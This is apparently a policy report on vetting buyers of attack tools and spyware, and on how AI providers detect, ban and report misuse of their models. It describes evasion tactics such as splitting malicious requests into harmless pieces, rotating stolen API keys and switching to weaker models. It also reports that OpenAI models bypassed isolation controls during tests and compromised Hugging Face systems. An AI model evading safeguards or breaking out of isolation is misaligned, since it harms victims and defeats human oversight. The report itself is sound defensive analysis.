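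The argument is weakest in the days after an exploit appears, when many organisations have not yet installed the fix. Unskilled criminals can then use an attack they could not otherwise have carried out. Defenders have to find and update every affected machine, because an attacker can get in through any one they miss.

Recorded Future's counts do little to settle the dispute, but they are evidence against the idea that vetting alone keeps a tool away from criminals. Metasploit ranked second in 2025, with just over 10% of the detected servers, far behind Cobalt Strike, whose makers had vetted their buyers for years. Recorded Future attributes Cobalt Strike's popularity to its ease of use, its wide range of functions and its leaked source code, among other things. Attackers appear to have preferred a better tool to a freely available one. The counts cannot rule out that Cobalt Strike would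 have been even more common without vetting.

In 2015, Softpedia reported that American export rules had led Rapid7 to screen users outside the United States and Canada who wanted the paid version of Metasploit or the free Community edition. Rapid7 would approve most requests, except those from foreign government agencies. The screening was therefore aimed at governments and did little about ordinary criminals, who could download the open-source framework without applying.

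A provider that publishes a model's weights faces much the same choice. But a model that can find new flaws remains useful after each fix, whereas an exploit in Metasploit becomes less useful as people fix the flaw it depends on.

### Brokers, bounties and the Trenchant thefts

A researcher who finds a zero-day can report it for free, claim a bug bounty from the software's maker or sell it to a broker. Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative buys flaws in other companies' products and reports them to those companies. It publishes details later, normally after giving the companies 120 days to produce a fix. Trend Micro earns its money back partly by protecting its own customers before the fix is ready.

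Zerodium, founded in 2015, was the best-known exploit broker to advertise its prices. By 2019 it was offering up to $2.5 million for an exploit that could take over an Android phone without any action by the owner. Its website described its customers as government institutions, mainly in Europe and North America. It did not name them, so a researcher who sold to Zerodium had to trust its judgement about who would use the exploit and against whom.

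The buyer's identity matters much less when a flaw is going to be fixed. A company that buys a report about its own product through a bounty has little reason to do anything but repair the flaw. A broker's customer usually wants the flaw to stay open, because a fix makes what they paid for worthless, so the broker has to rely on vetting its buyers.

Careful vetting of buyers did not protect Trenchant, an exploit-development unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris, from theft by an insider. Its product was meant only for the US government and selected allies, but its general manager, Peter Williams, stole at least eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the broker says it resells exploits to buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government.

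The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* describes how Williams signed several written contracts with the broker, which agreed to pay him once for each sale and then periodically for technical support. A US attorney said the sales were worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency and that the tools would have given Russia access to millions of devices. Williams admitted that his thefts cost his employer $35 million. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to more than seven years in prison and ordered him to forfeit assets including $1.3 million, a house and watches. CyberScoop reported that the US Treasury also imposed sanctions on the broker.

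Williams had previously worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency. Most background checks would have counted that in his favour, and it presumably helped him get the job that gave him access. An AI provider faces the same risk if its staff can use a model without its safeguards or copy its weights, and so does each customer with a high level of access. When they design controls on insiders, they have to assume that some people who passed every check will later switch sides.

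### Hacking Team's customer list

Hacking Team, an Italian company, sold spyware called Remote Control System. In July 2015, hackers released about 400 gigabytes of its emails and documents. The Intercept (2015) then summarised the company's public policy on choosing customers, in which Hacking Team said it sold only to governments, investigated reports of human rights abuses and complied with international blacklists. But the company had never given an example of cutting off a customer over human rights.

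Sudan was a particularly problematic customer because it was under a UN arms embargo. Motherboard found contracts and invoices for two payments of €480,000 from Sudan's intelligence service, the second in September 2012. UN investigators had followed up five times to ask whether the company had ever done business with Sudan, and had received no answer. According to Global Voices, a leaked spreadsheet of clients marked Sudan and Russia as "not officially supported", which suggests that they may not have passed a normal review.

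Other entries also conflicted with the company's public statements. Hacking Team had said that it did not use intermediaries or deal with repressive regimes. *Online Surveillance Firm ‘Hacking Team’ Gets Hacked*, by the investigative journalism network OCCRP, reported that Azerbaijan's defence ministry had bought a licence in 2013 through an intermediary in California. *Eight things we know so far from the Hacking Team hack*, by the campaign group Privacy International, counted three Moroccan agencies among the buyers, two of which still had access in 2015.

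Unlike Fortra, which did not know that Conti was behind a purchase, Hacking Team knew it was dealing with Sudan's intelligence service and took the money, so better identity checks would not have helped. Hacking Team does appear to have eventually canceled the contract.

From outside, though, Hacking Team's policy looked much like one the company meant to follow. Customers, investigators and the public learned otherwise only because somebody hacked the company. An AI provider that wants people to trust its vetting therefore needs to do more than describe it. It could publish how many applicants it refused and how many customers it cut off, and let an independent auditor examine some of its decisions, including those that brought in the most money.

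### NSO Group and the WhatsApp lawsuit

The Israeli company NSO Group makes Pegasus, spyware that can take over a phone and read its messages. NSO has long said that it sells only to government agencies it has vetted, for use against terrorists and serious criminals. After losing in court in May 2025, it again insisted that its technology was used responsibly. Amnesty International's *Ruling against NSO Group in Whatsapp case* (2025) includes that response and also reports that Pegasus infected the phone of Jatupat Boonpattararaksa, a Thai activist, three times in 2021.

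NSO's checks could have worked as the company described and still failed to prevent abuse, because a genuine, licensed government agency that can pay may then point the spyware at a journalist. A check before the sale covers the customer, but the harm depends on whom the customer targets afterwards. According to court papers unsealed in November 2024, NSO had disconnected ten customers for abusing Pegasus, so it could withdraw the service, but by then the abuse had already happened.

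WhatsApp sued NSO Group in 2019 after finding that someone had used a zero-day in its service to deliver spyware to about 1,400 users. It accused NSO of breaking federal and Californian computer-crime laws and WhatsApp's terms through its role in developing and deploying Pegasus. NSO replied that it was not responsible for what its clients did. The court rejected that argument, as JURIST's *US jury orders NSO Group to pay WhatsApp $168M in damages* reports, and found NSO liable in December 2024.

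NSO's part in running the attacks made its argument harder to accept. WhatsApp said in its court filings that a customer only had to enter a phone number and NSO's system did the rest. That is far more control than Fortra has over a copy of Cobalt Strike, and closer to the control an AI provider has. But NSO built Pegasus to break into phones and looked for ways in through WhatsApp in particular, so a court might not treat the provider of a general-purpose model the same way.

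The remedies changed considerably after the trial:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | A jury awarded WhatsApp about $444,000 in compensation and $167.3 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter |
| 17 October 2025 | Judge Phyllis Hamilton cut the punitive damages to about $4 million and permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp users |
| By May 2026 | NSO had appealed against the finding of liability, the injunction and the damages |

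The judge thought courts had not yet seen enough cases of unlawful surveillance in the smartphone era to call NSO's conduct "particularly egregious". She therefore capped the punitive damages at nine times the compensation, according to Scroll.in's *US court bars NSO Group from using spyware to target WhatsApp users*. The compensation was $444,000, so the cap was about $4 million.

The cap tied punitive damages to WhatsApp's own losses, which were small. The roughly 1,400 people whose phones were targeted were not plaintiffs, so the award did not account for the harm to them. A company deciding how much to spend on vetting might reasonably treat damages of this size as an ordinary business expense.

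NSO could not easily dismiss the injunction, which it had argued would put its whole enterprise at risk and "force it out of business", as SecurityWeek reported. The order does not cover Facebook, Instagram or Threads, because Judge Hamilton declined to include them without more evidence of harm there. Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026) records that NSO had appealed, so the result may change again.

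The case also shows how hard it can be for an outsider to check what a seller says about itself. According to Courthouse News, NSO had faced sanctions for defying orders to hand over the complete Pegasus code. An activist whose phone has been hacked usually can't afford more than five years of litigation, as WhatsApp's owner, Meta, could.

### Export controls on intrusion software

Governments have also tried to vet buyers through export controls. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, member countries agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, and each then controls exports under its own laws. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the members, then 41 countries, added rules on intrusion software in December 2013. Intrusion software is, roughly, code that gets past a device's defences to take data or change how the device works.

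The rules covered systems for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but did not directly control the software itself. The members wanted to restrict companies like Hacking Team without banning every exploit a researcher might write.

Security researchers thought the wording still covered them. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version in May 2015, they objected that someone who discovered a flaw might need a licence to explain it to a foreign software maker, and that a company with offices in two countries might need one before its own engineers could discuss an attack on its network. They warned that attackers could keep using a flaw while defenders waited for a licence. Penetration testers also worried about taking their tools abroad.

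The United States did not put that draft into force and instead renegotiated it with the other members. In December 2017 the members exempted technical information exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. They also narrowed the software rule by using the term "command and control" in place of broad language about operating and communicating with intrusion software. American rules based on the revised text took effect in March 2022. They include an exception that lets exporters send many security products abroad without a licence but keeps tighter limits on some governments and countries.

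The revised export controls give sellers a clear reason to refuse some buyers. MDSec says that Britain classes Nighthawk as software for generating, controlling or delivering intrusion software. The company has chosen not to seek licences for countries outside its existing permissions. But a licence depends largely on the buyer's location and apparent identity, and MDSec warns that a criminal could form a shell company in an approved country. Export officials also cannot see what a customer does with the software after delivery.

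The researchers' objection matters for AI providers too. A rule that makes defenders ask permission before sharing details of a flaw can do harm even if every request is eventually approved, because attackers do not have to wait.

### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to address problems in the market that export controls had not fixed. It brings together governments, companies, academics and campaigners to set standards for spyware, exploits and hackers for hire. UK intelligence estimates that about 100 countries have bought such capabilities (Panagiotopoulos, 2026, Tech Policy Press).

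*The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (UK government, April 2025) covers how governments develop, buy, transfer and use these tools, but it is non-binding. Twenty-seven countries had signed it by July 2026.

*International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026), from the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an alliance of technology companies, describes a study that found little evidence that the code's signatories had changed how they handled these tools. Spyware companies or their infrastructure were still present in seven signatory countries, including the United States, France and Germany. A year or so is a short time to judge a diplomatic agreement, but the code has no penalty to make a reluctant government act faster.

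The process also attracts the wrong companies. The Record reported criticism that industry participants such as NCC Group, YesWeHack and Thales do not sell the products that cause concern. Fortra, which has also joined, already had commercial and legal reasons to fight misuse of its product. A spyware company that profits from secrecy has much less reason to attend.

Lawfare raises a more basic objection, that nobody has made clear how to measure "responsible use". Without a measure, a company can call its vetting responsible whatever its customers do. Lawfare also warns that pressure on the open market may push trade underground. Both problems would affect the industry guidelines that Britain and France plan to help develop. Those guidelines would be more useful if they required sellers to record how customers use a product and act on what they find, since Hacking Team could have satisfied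 a rule that required only a written policy.

### What carries over to a hosted model

A provider that hosts its model on its own computers can watch for misuse and cut a customer off, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002. Fortra has much less view of, and control over, how customers use Cobalt Strike. The software reports back to Fortra only through its update process, and if a licence expires while the software's server is running, the server continues for up to 14 days before it shuts down.

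The provider is also better protected against the kind of leak that undid Cobalt Strike's vetting. A dishonest customer can share an account or resell access, but has no copy of the model to keep using after a ban. The provider would lose this advantage if somebody stole the weights, and thieves running the model privately would be harder to find than criminals running Cobalt Strike servers.

An AI provider with millions of customers, however, cannot meet each prospective buyer on a two-hour video call, as MDSec can. Asking why a buyer would need the tool was useful with the police department, but it does not help vet a member of the public who wants a general-purpose model, because almost everyone has a plausible reason to use one. The question becomes useful again when a customer asks for reduced safeguards, which is one reason the AI providers concentrate their checks there.

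| Matter | Older trades | Hosted general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Asking why a buyer needs the product | Often revealing, because few organisations need attack tools | Useful for restricted access, but not for ordinary accounts |
| Front companies | Conti got a licence through a legitimate business | Same risk, through a customer who shares or resells access |
| Seeing what customers do | Fortra sees little after a sale | The provider can see requests, but an attacker may split work between accounts or companies |
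| Ending access | Hard once criminals have a cracked copy | Immediate for an account, though the person may return with another |
| Leaked copies | One leak can supply everybody | A problem if someone steals or publishes the weights |
| Tracing an attack to a customer | Cobalt Strike puts a customer number in its attack files | Code written by a model usually has no such mark, so the provider has to search its records |
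| Dishonest insiders | Williams bypassed Trenchant's short customer list | Same risk from the provider's staff and its customers' staff |
| Pressure to keep a customer | One government contract can be worth a great deal | Small for most individual accounts, but greater for large business customers |
| Effect of shutting the product down | Police could target cracked copies without stopping licensed ones | One service supports millions of people, so a general shutdown would hurt mostly honest users |
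| Effect of a wrong ban | A tester loses one specialised tool | A customer may lose a tool used for coding, writing and other daily work as well |

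## Monitoring accounts and cutting off misuse

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* sets out six steps for dealing with customers who misuse the company's models. Staff detect suspicious activity, investigate it, work out who is behind it where the evidence allows, ban the accounts, improve the safeguards and share what they learn.

### From a signal to a ban

Providers run some checks while the model is answering and others afterwards. The classifiers that block requests have to work within seconds, usually on a single request or conversation. Later checks can compare everything an account has sent over days or weeks. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of someone who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of one request, hoping that one will get past the safeguards. Any single version might look like a harmless mistake, but hundreds of them are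 very unlikely to be accidental.

OpenAI also has a step between blocking an answer and closing an account. *Cybersecurity checks*, in a version that covers the GPT-6 Cyber model released in November 2026, says OpenAI can temporarily withdraw a model from a business when suspicious activity in its traffic passes a set threshold. If a business that builds a product on the model attaches a separate identifier to each of its users, OpenAI can cut off one user, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may cut off the whole business. A customer who needs access back before a seven-day period ends has to contact support.

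Some customers get a warning before they lose access. Under checks that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, an organisation that repeatedly reaches high risk thresholds gets an error and a warning email, and loses access if the requests continue for a set period, usually seven days. Anthropic warns business customers based on violations across their whole account. A warning helps an honest company find the user causing trouble, but it also gives an attacker time to move elsewhere.

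Human investigators then have to establish what the customer was doing. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking operator who used several ChatGPT accounts to develop malware for stealing passwords and controlling victims' computers. The model refused openly malicious requests, so the operator asked for components that were harmless in themselves and probably assembled them elsewhere. The operator kept returning to the same code in different conversations, which suggested a continuing project rather than a few experiments. OpenAI also saw the people behind the accounts posting evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for Russian-speaking criminals. A red team might have asked for very similar code, but it would have had no reason to show it off there. OpenAI disabled all the accounts it had linked to the activity.

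Outside evidence helped in other cases too. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), a second case study, describes a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that reportedly also sent phishing messages. Anthropic found a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Wagner mercenary group.

A provider can ban an account for breaking its terms without knowing who owns it. Working out who is behind it is still worth the effort, because the provider can then look for the same group's other accounts and close them together. Technical skill has become a poor clue to who is responsible. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen individuals run campaigns that would once have required a team.

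Investigators also have to decide when to act. Watching a group for longer may reveal more of its accounts, but the group can keep attacking in the meantime. Anthropic banned GTG-1002's accounts as it found them, which is easy to justify when a group is breaking into real networks.

The provider then uses what investigators learn to improve its safeguards. After removing the influence operation, Anthropic built automatic detection for the operation's behavior. It also added monitoring for activity related to GTG-10007, the group in Changsha that combined vulnerability research with espionage.

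### How many flags are wrong

Because attackers are rare, account detectors, like request filters, mostly flag honest people. The following example is illustrative. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are malicious. Its detector catches 95% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- **Malicious accounts flagged:** 0.95 × 1,000 = 950
- **Honest accounts flagged:** 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990
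- **All accounts flagged:** 10,940, of which 8.7% are malicious

If the provider banned every flagged account automatically, it would ban more than ten honest customers for each attacker and still miss 50 attackers. If a person reviewed each flag instead, at 20 minutes per account, the reviews would take about 3,650 hours, or roughly two years of one person's work.

Suppose the reviewers confirm 90% of the malicious accounts they see and wrongly confirm 2% of the honest ones. Or suppose the provider skips the review and raises the detector's threshold, so that it catches only 60% of attackers but flags just one honest account in 10,000. The results would be:

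| Policy | Malicious accounts banned | Honest accounts banned | Share of bans that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban every flagged account | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| Ban after human review | 855 | 200 | 81% |
| Ban automatically at the higher threshold | 600 | 100 | 86% |

The higher threshold takes few resources and results in few mistakes, but it leaves 400 attackers active. A provider would do better to combine the two policies by banning accounts automatically in the clearest cases and having people review the rest.

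The example also shows why investigators want a second kind of evidence. Before the flag, the odds that an account is malicious are 1 to 999. The detector is 95 times as likely to flag a malicious account as an honest one, so a flag raises the odds to 95 to 999, or the 8.7% probability given above. A second, independent signal that is equally strong would multiply the odds by 95 again and raise the probability to about 90%.

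But the signals have to be independent. A penetration tester whose work sets off the detector on Monday will probably set it off again on Tuesday, so twenty flags on one account may be little more evidence of misuse than one. A link to a criminal forum adds much more, because it comes from a source other than the detector and few honest testers have one.

### Wrongful bans and appeals

In April 2026, Anthropic's safeguards automatically suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, cutting employees off from data and everyday workflows, according to OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that the suspension appeared to be a false positive and that the company could appeal only through a Google form. Anthropic later restored access.

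Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. The total covers every kind of violation, including opening an account from an unsupported country, so it is no measure of hacking. Anthropic publishes figures for appeals as well:

| Period | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2025 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

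The rise could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes in 2026 than in late 2025, or that it reviewed appeals more generously. The mix of bans may also have changed, since Anthropic was banning far more accounts than the 690,000 it banned in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025).

The share of bans that were mistaken is probably higher than the 0.4% found by dividing 42,000 by 11.4 million, because there was only about one appeal for every 29 bans. People who run thousands of fake accounts have little reason to appeal the loss of one, but some honest users presumably don't appeal either. In the illustrative example, if the provider banned all 10,940 flagged accounts and one in five honest customers appealed and won, nearly 8,000 honest customers would still be banned.

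A slow appeal can do as much damage as a failed one, and Anthropic has warned that its replies to appeals were taking longer than normal. Members of a suspended organisation can request a review, and banned users can export their data, though Anthropic may restrict what they can take. A provider could phone organisations it has already verified before suspending their access, unless an attack seems to be under way. Anthropic already has a security contact at some of these organisations because it collects one from firms that want to use its cyber programme for clients.

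### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

Reviewers can't look at every flag at once, so they need to know which accounts are likely to be most dangerous. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample was not random, because it included only accounts with enough detail to match against MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

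They gave each account a score from 0 to 100, the AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES, which adds together three parts:

- the threat profile of the person or group behind the account
- how much the model contributed to the harm they asked for
- the impact, whether observed or only possible

Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero in one makes the whole score zero. Suppose someone has used the model to write working malware, but investigators know of no victim. A formula that multiplied by impact would rate the case as no risk, while ARiES still gives it points for the threat and for the model's help. The drawback is that ARiES can't predict whether an attack will succeed. It ranks cases by how much attention they deserve.

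The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers at first used the model mostly to prepare, then increasingly used it inside networks they had already entered. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. How the accounts were selected could also matter, because those with detailed evidence may be the ones that did the most.

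Anthropic also designed the score, wrote the summaries it was based on and graded its own data. Outsiders see only anonymised results, so they can't check whether another team would have put the same accounts in the same categories. The figures are reasonable evidence that the cases Anthropic caught and documented became more serious, but much weaker evidence about attackers in general.

Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. When Guru and colleagues removed skill from the risk score, the correlation between skill and the rest of the score was only 0.28, so skill accounts for about 8% (0.28 squared) of the variation. The number of techniques an attacker used was no better a guide, with a correlation of 0.27. The median account used 16 techniques. GTG-1002 used 30 and got the maximum score of 100, yet several low-risk accounts used more than 30. GTG-1002 differed in having a framework that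 let the model carry out one stage of an attack after another by itself.

The correlation with skill may be weaker in this sample than among attackers as a whole. If Anthropic tends to notice unskilled people only when they do something alarming, the many who are unskilled and fairly harmless are missing from the data. But reviewers also see only flagged accounts, so a team that started with the most expert-looking ones would often not review the most dangerous ones first.

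The best marker was lateral movement, moving from one machine to another inside a network after breaking in. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this averaged a score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Guru and colleagues say they gave lateral movement one of the highest weights in their scoring, so the weighting may account for some of the link.

A detector that looked only for lateral movement would have missed 94% of the accounts, because the other 778 did not use Claude for it. Far more accounts, 560, used Claude to write malware. Penetration testers also practise lateral movement, and the study has no honest customers for comparison. A provider can therefore use lateral movement to decide which flagged accounts to review first, but it shouldn't ban anyone for that alone.

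### Stolen keys and fraudulent resellers

If an attacker uses a customer's stolen API key, account monitoring can detect the attack but attribute it to the wrong person. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes three operations in which attackers used stolen customer keys.

GTG-50029, a lone French-speaking hacktivist, attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. The hacktivist built a tool to find working API keys that companies had accidentally left in public software packages. The tool switched between the keys, which mixed the hacktivist's requests in with those of the rightful owners. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys, and the hacktivist breached at least 14 of the 42 targets.

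GTG-50020, the group that stole keys from an AI vendor's test environment, automatically switched from its own keys to the stolen ones. It used them to continue attacking the vendor and several unrelated targets. It then attacked about thirty AI companies from the same infrastructure in roughly four days. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks and broke into a French retail chain during that time.

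Other thieves sell the keys and login sessions they steal. According to Anthropic, brokers pass these to fraudulent resellers, who offer cheap access to Claude and replace each key when its allowance runs out. One reseller, a group Anthropic calls GTG-50021, advertised discounted Claude access but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole customers' Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers.

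When an attacker uses someone else's API key, the provider's records point to the key's owner. If the provider bans that account, a shop might lose its customer-service chatbot while the attacker switches to another key. The provider should instead cancel the key, contact the owner and keep the rest of the account open. OpenAI's identifiers for individual users don't help much here, because the software that holds the key also supplies the identifier.

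To recognise a stolen key, a provider has to notice activity that doesn't fit the customer. This is easy when a key issued for a chatbot is suddenly used to scan foreign networks. It is harder when the key belongs to a security company, whose ordinary work looks much like an attack, or when the attack is spread over dozens of keys. The provider also needs a record of what each customer normally does, which many customers would prefer it not to keep.

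### Privacy and data retention

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has by default kept requests to and answers from its Mythos-class models, including the public Fable versions, for 30 days. The rule applies even to businesses that had arranged for Anthropic to keep nothing, and to those that buy the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. By default, no employee can read the conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can do so in limited circumstances, such as when an automatic system flags something. A log they can't alter records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

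Security customers' conversations may contain unfixed flaws, passwords and client names. A month's worth would be valuable to a thief, however well the provider guards it. Banks and law firms also have legal duties to control who sees their information. The Stack wrote of enterprise customers "put off" by the policy. Thirty days is also a compromise for investigators. It would have covered most or all of GTG-50029's month-long campaign, but the provider would never hold all the records of a slow, six-month attack at once.

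Both large providers then offered businesses an alternative. On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across conversations without showing them to OpenAI's staff. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's 30-day rule. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that more than 100 customers had helped design.

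| Arrangement | Who stores the conversations | What the provider's staff can see | Who investigates a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | Anthropic or the cloud company | Flagged conversations | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, if it chooses | Nothing, if the customer chooses fully automated review | The customer |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI in a form only the customer can decrypt | The type and severity of the problem | The customer, though OpenAI can still restrict access |

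Anthropic's new system should work well when the customer is the victim. A bank warned about a stolen key has strong reason to act, and its staff can judge what is normal better than an outsider can. The system is weaker when the customer is an attacker, such as a front company like the one that bought Cobalt Strike for Conti, because the warning would go to the attacker. Anthropic has to rely on its eligibility checks to keep such customers out.

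OpenAI's system lets the company act against a dishonest customer but gives it very little information to act on. An alert that reads "cyber, high severity" would fit both an authorised penetration test and a real break-in. To appeal, a customer may have to hand over the conversations the system was meant to keep private.

Exemptions leave further gaps. Until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is ready, Anthropic lets some organisations use Fable for internal work with no data retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* notes that real-time classifiers still apply to their traffic, but nobody can search the conversations later. OpenAI has a similar exemption, which keeps customers' content out of its abuse-monitoring logs. OpenAI partly makes up for this by blocking individual suspicious requests from those customers.

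The same problem affects Anthropic's programme for verified security professionals. Exempt organisations can use every model in the programme, including Mythos, internally without data retention. Anthropic may therefore have the fewest records of some of the customers it blocks least. These customers are probably large, reputable companies, but a thief would particularly want their access.

Sometimes the gap comes from the cloud company that resells the model. As of December 2026, Amazon's AI model service, Bedrock, did not support human review of automatic safety flags, which Anthropic requires by default for verified security work. Anthropic therefore allowed such work on Bedrock only for organisations that were exempt from data retention. This prevents most customers from doing high-risk work there unmonitored, but Anthropic doesn't keep the conversations of the few it allows.

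### After a ban

A banned attacker can open another account. According to The AI Brief's *Our commitment to community safety*, a repost of an OpenAI statement, OpenAI may respond by banning the person's other accounts and trying to detect new ones. This is difficult when the attacker has prepared for a ban. In 2026, Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it says the Chinese company Alibaba was using to copy Claude's abilities, but the operation quickly moved to a second pool. Copying a model is a different kind of misuse from hacking, but the case shows that banning individual accounts achieves little against a group that has thousands of them.

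Anthropic now tries to trace such accounts to the organisation behind them and act against all of them together. It can also require an identity check when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. This makes each new account harder to get, though GTG-50020 had already found ways to get fake accounts through other companies' identity checks.

Attackers can also change models, and some use several from the start. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned after earlier bans and used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video models. OpenAI's February 2026 report, also titled *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, warns that attackers might use different models at different stages of their work. A ban by one provider may therefore stop only part of an operation.

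A ban disrupts a group less if the group keeps its notes and tools on its own machines. GTG-10007 saved its target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions, so it could probably have continued much of its work with another capable model. After a ban, it would still have needed time to adapt its tools, and it might have had to settle for a weaker model.

How much a ban achieves depends on what the attacker can use next. Anthropic reports that the Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to copy Fable's security skills, gave up when the safeguards spoiled its results, and switched to two models that its staff thought were less well protected: one from another American company, and Anthropic's own older model, Opus 4.6. If a provider strengthens the safeguards on only its newest model, attackers blocked there may switch to its older ones.

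## Warning victims, other providers and governments

Banning an attacker's accounts does little to protect companies the attacker has already broken into. The attacker may still have those companies' passwords, or malware running on their machines, and can continue the attack with another provider's model. The provider's records may show which networks the attacker reached and how, while the victims may not know they have been breached.

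American law mostly lets the provider decide whom to tell. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that exchange information about attacks, but it creates no duty to share information or warn anyone. The moral case for warning is stronger than the legal one, because a warning usually takes the provider little effort and may prevent a serious loss.

It makes sense for the provider to first warn whoever can stop the harm soonest. The times below are rough targets, not legal deadlines. An indicator of compromise is a trace of an attack that others can search for, such as an internet address or a file's digital fingerprint.

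| Recipient | What helps them | How soon | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | Which machines and accounts the attacker reached, when and how | Within hours | Other victims' names and data |
| Owner of a stolen API key | Which key, when the misuse began and where it came from | As soon as the provider has cancelled the key | The thief's conversations about other targets |
| Other AI providers | Servers, files and habits that would identify the attacker | The same day | Victims' names, stolen data, unrelated conversations |
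| Security firms | Indicators of compromise and a description of the method | Within days, or sooner if the attack is spreading | Victims' names, details of unfixed flaws |
| Police and national cyber agencies | The same indicators, evidence of who the attacker is, and victims the provider can't reach | At once if lives are at risk, otherwise within days | Records of uninvolved customers |

### Victims and the owners of stolen keys

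Anthropic spent ten days investigating GTG-1002, which could complete a stage of an attack within hours. A provider that finished such an investigation before warning anybody would leave victims exposed for too long. It can instead send a short warning before it knows who the attacker is, and add details later.

The warning should separate what the provider has confirmed from what appears only in the model's output to the attacker. Claude gave GTG-1002's operators passwords that did not work. A provider that repeated such output as fact in a warning would send the victim looking for a break-in that had not happened.

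Email may also be the wrong way to send the warning, because the intruder could be reading the victim's mail. The company that first sold Cobalt Strike phoned the hacked police department for this reason. The provider should give victims a way to check that the warning is genuine, since an unexpected message about stolen passwords looks like a scam.

Contacting the network's owner could also prevent a wrongful ban, since the owner can say whether it hired the supposed attacker to run a penetration test. The provider should ask someone senior, because a red team's client often keeps the exercise secret from the staff it is testing.

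Organisations that the attacker failed to breach also need to hear, because they could still face a second attempt with a different model.

Sometimes a provider's own model carries out the intrusion. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its models bypassed isolation controls during internal security tests in July 2026 and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In such a case, the provider has the records and does not have to weigh a customer's privacy against the victim's need to know, so it has little excuse for a slow warning.

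After cancelling a stolen API key, the provider should immediately tell the owner how to get a new one and, if it knows, where the old one leaked. Otherwise, an owner whose key was in a public software package, like those GTG-50029 used, might publish the new key in the same place. An owner whose key was stolen in a break-in, like the AI vendor that GTG-50020 attacked, also needs the full warning for victims, because a new key won't remove the intruder.

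### Helping another provider recognise an attacker

Suppose, in an invented case, that a man uses provider A's model to break into dental clinics and demand ransoms. Provider A bans him. The next day he opens an account with provider B under a new name, with a new email address and payment card. Provider A has several details that it could share:

| Detail | How easily he can change it | Who else might match it |
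|---|---|---|
| Name and email address | In minutes | Someone whose identity he stole |
| Address of the VPN (a service that hides a user's location) | In minutes | Thousands of the VPN's other customers |
| Fingerprint of his malware file | In minutes, since any edit changes it | Analysts studying the malware |
| Address of the server his malware reports to | With more trouble, because the malware on victims' machines uses it | Analysts and the clinics' own security staff |
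| Instructions he gives the model at the start of each session | In an hour or so, if he knows they gave him away | Hardly anyone, if they are distinctive |
| The order in which he works and the tools he uses | Slowly, because his whole routine depends on them | Penetration testers with similar habits |

Provider B searches its records and finds that the VPN address matches 2,000 accounts, too many to identify the attacker from that alone. The server address matches only three accounts. Two belong to security companies that pasted the malware into the model to find out what it does. The third account's owner asked the model to make the malware harder to remove. He also uses the VPN and begins his sessions with almost the same instructions that provider A described. Provider B's reviewers read the flagged conversations, confirm what he is doing and ban him based on their own evidence.

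The name and email address, the most personal details, helped least. Provider A didn't need to send its customer's conversations either, only a description of his opening instructions. If provider B then found a new server address, it could share it with provider A, which would help provider A and the clinics.

If the man reached provider B's model through a business with a zero-retention arrangement, provider B might have no records to search and could only watch for new requests.

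### Security firms, police and national agencies

A security firm can turn the address of an attacker's server into a detection rule that protects all its clients, including organisations the AI provider has never heard of. A provider should send such addresses to many firms at once, because telling only one would give it a commercial advantage. Attackers may learn of a widely shared warning and change their servers, which is another reason to tell known victims first.

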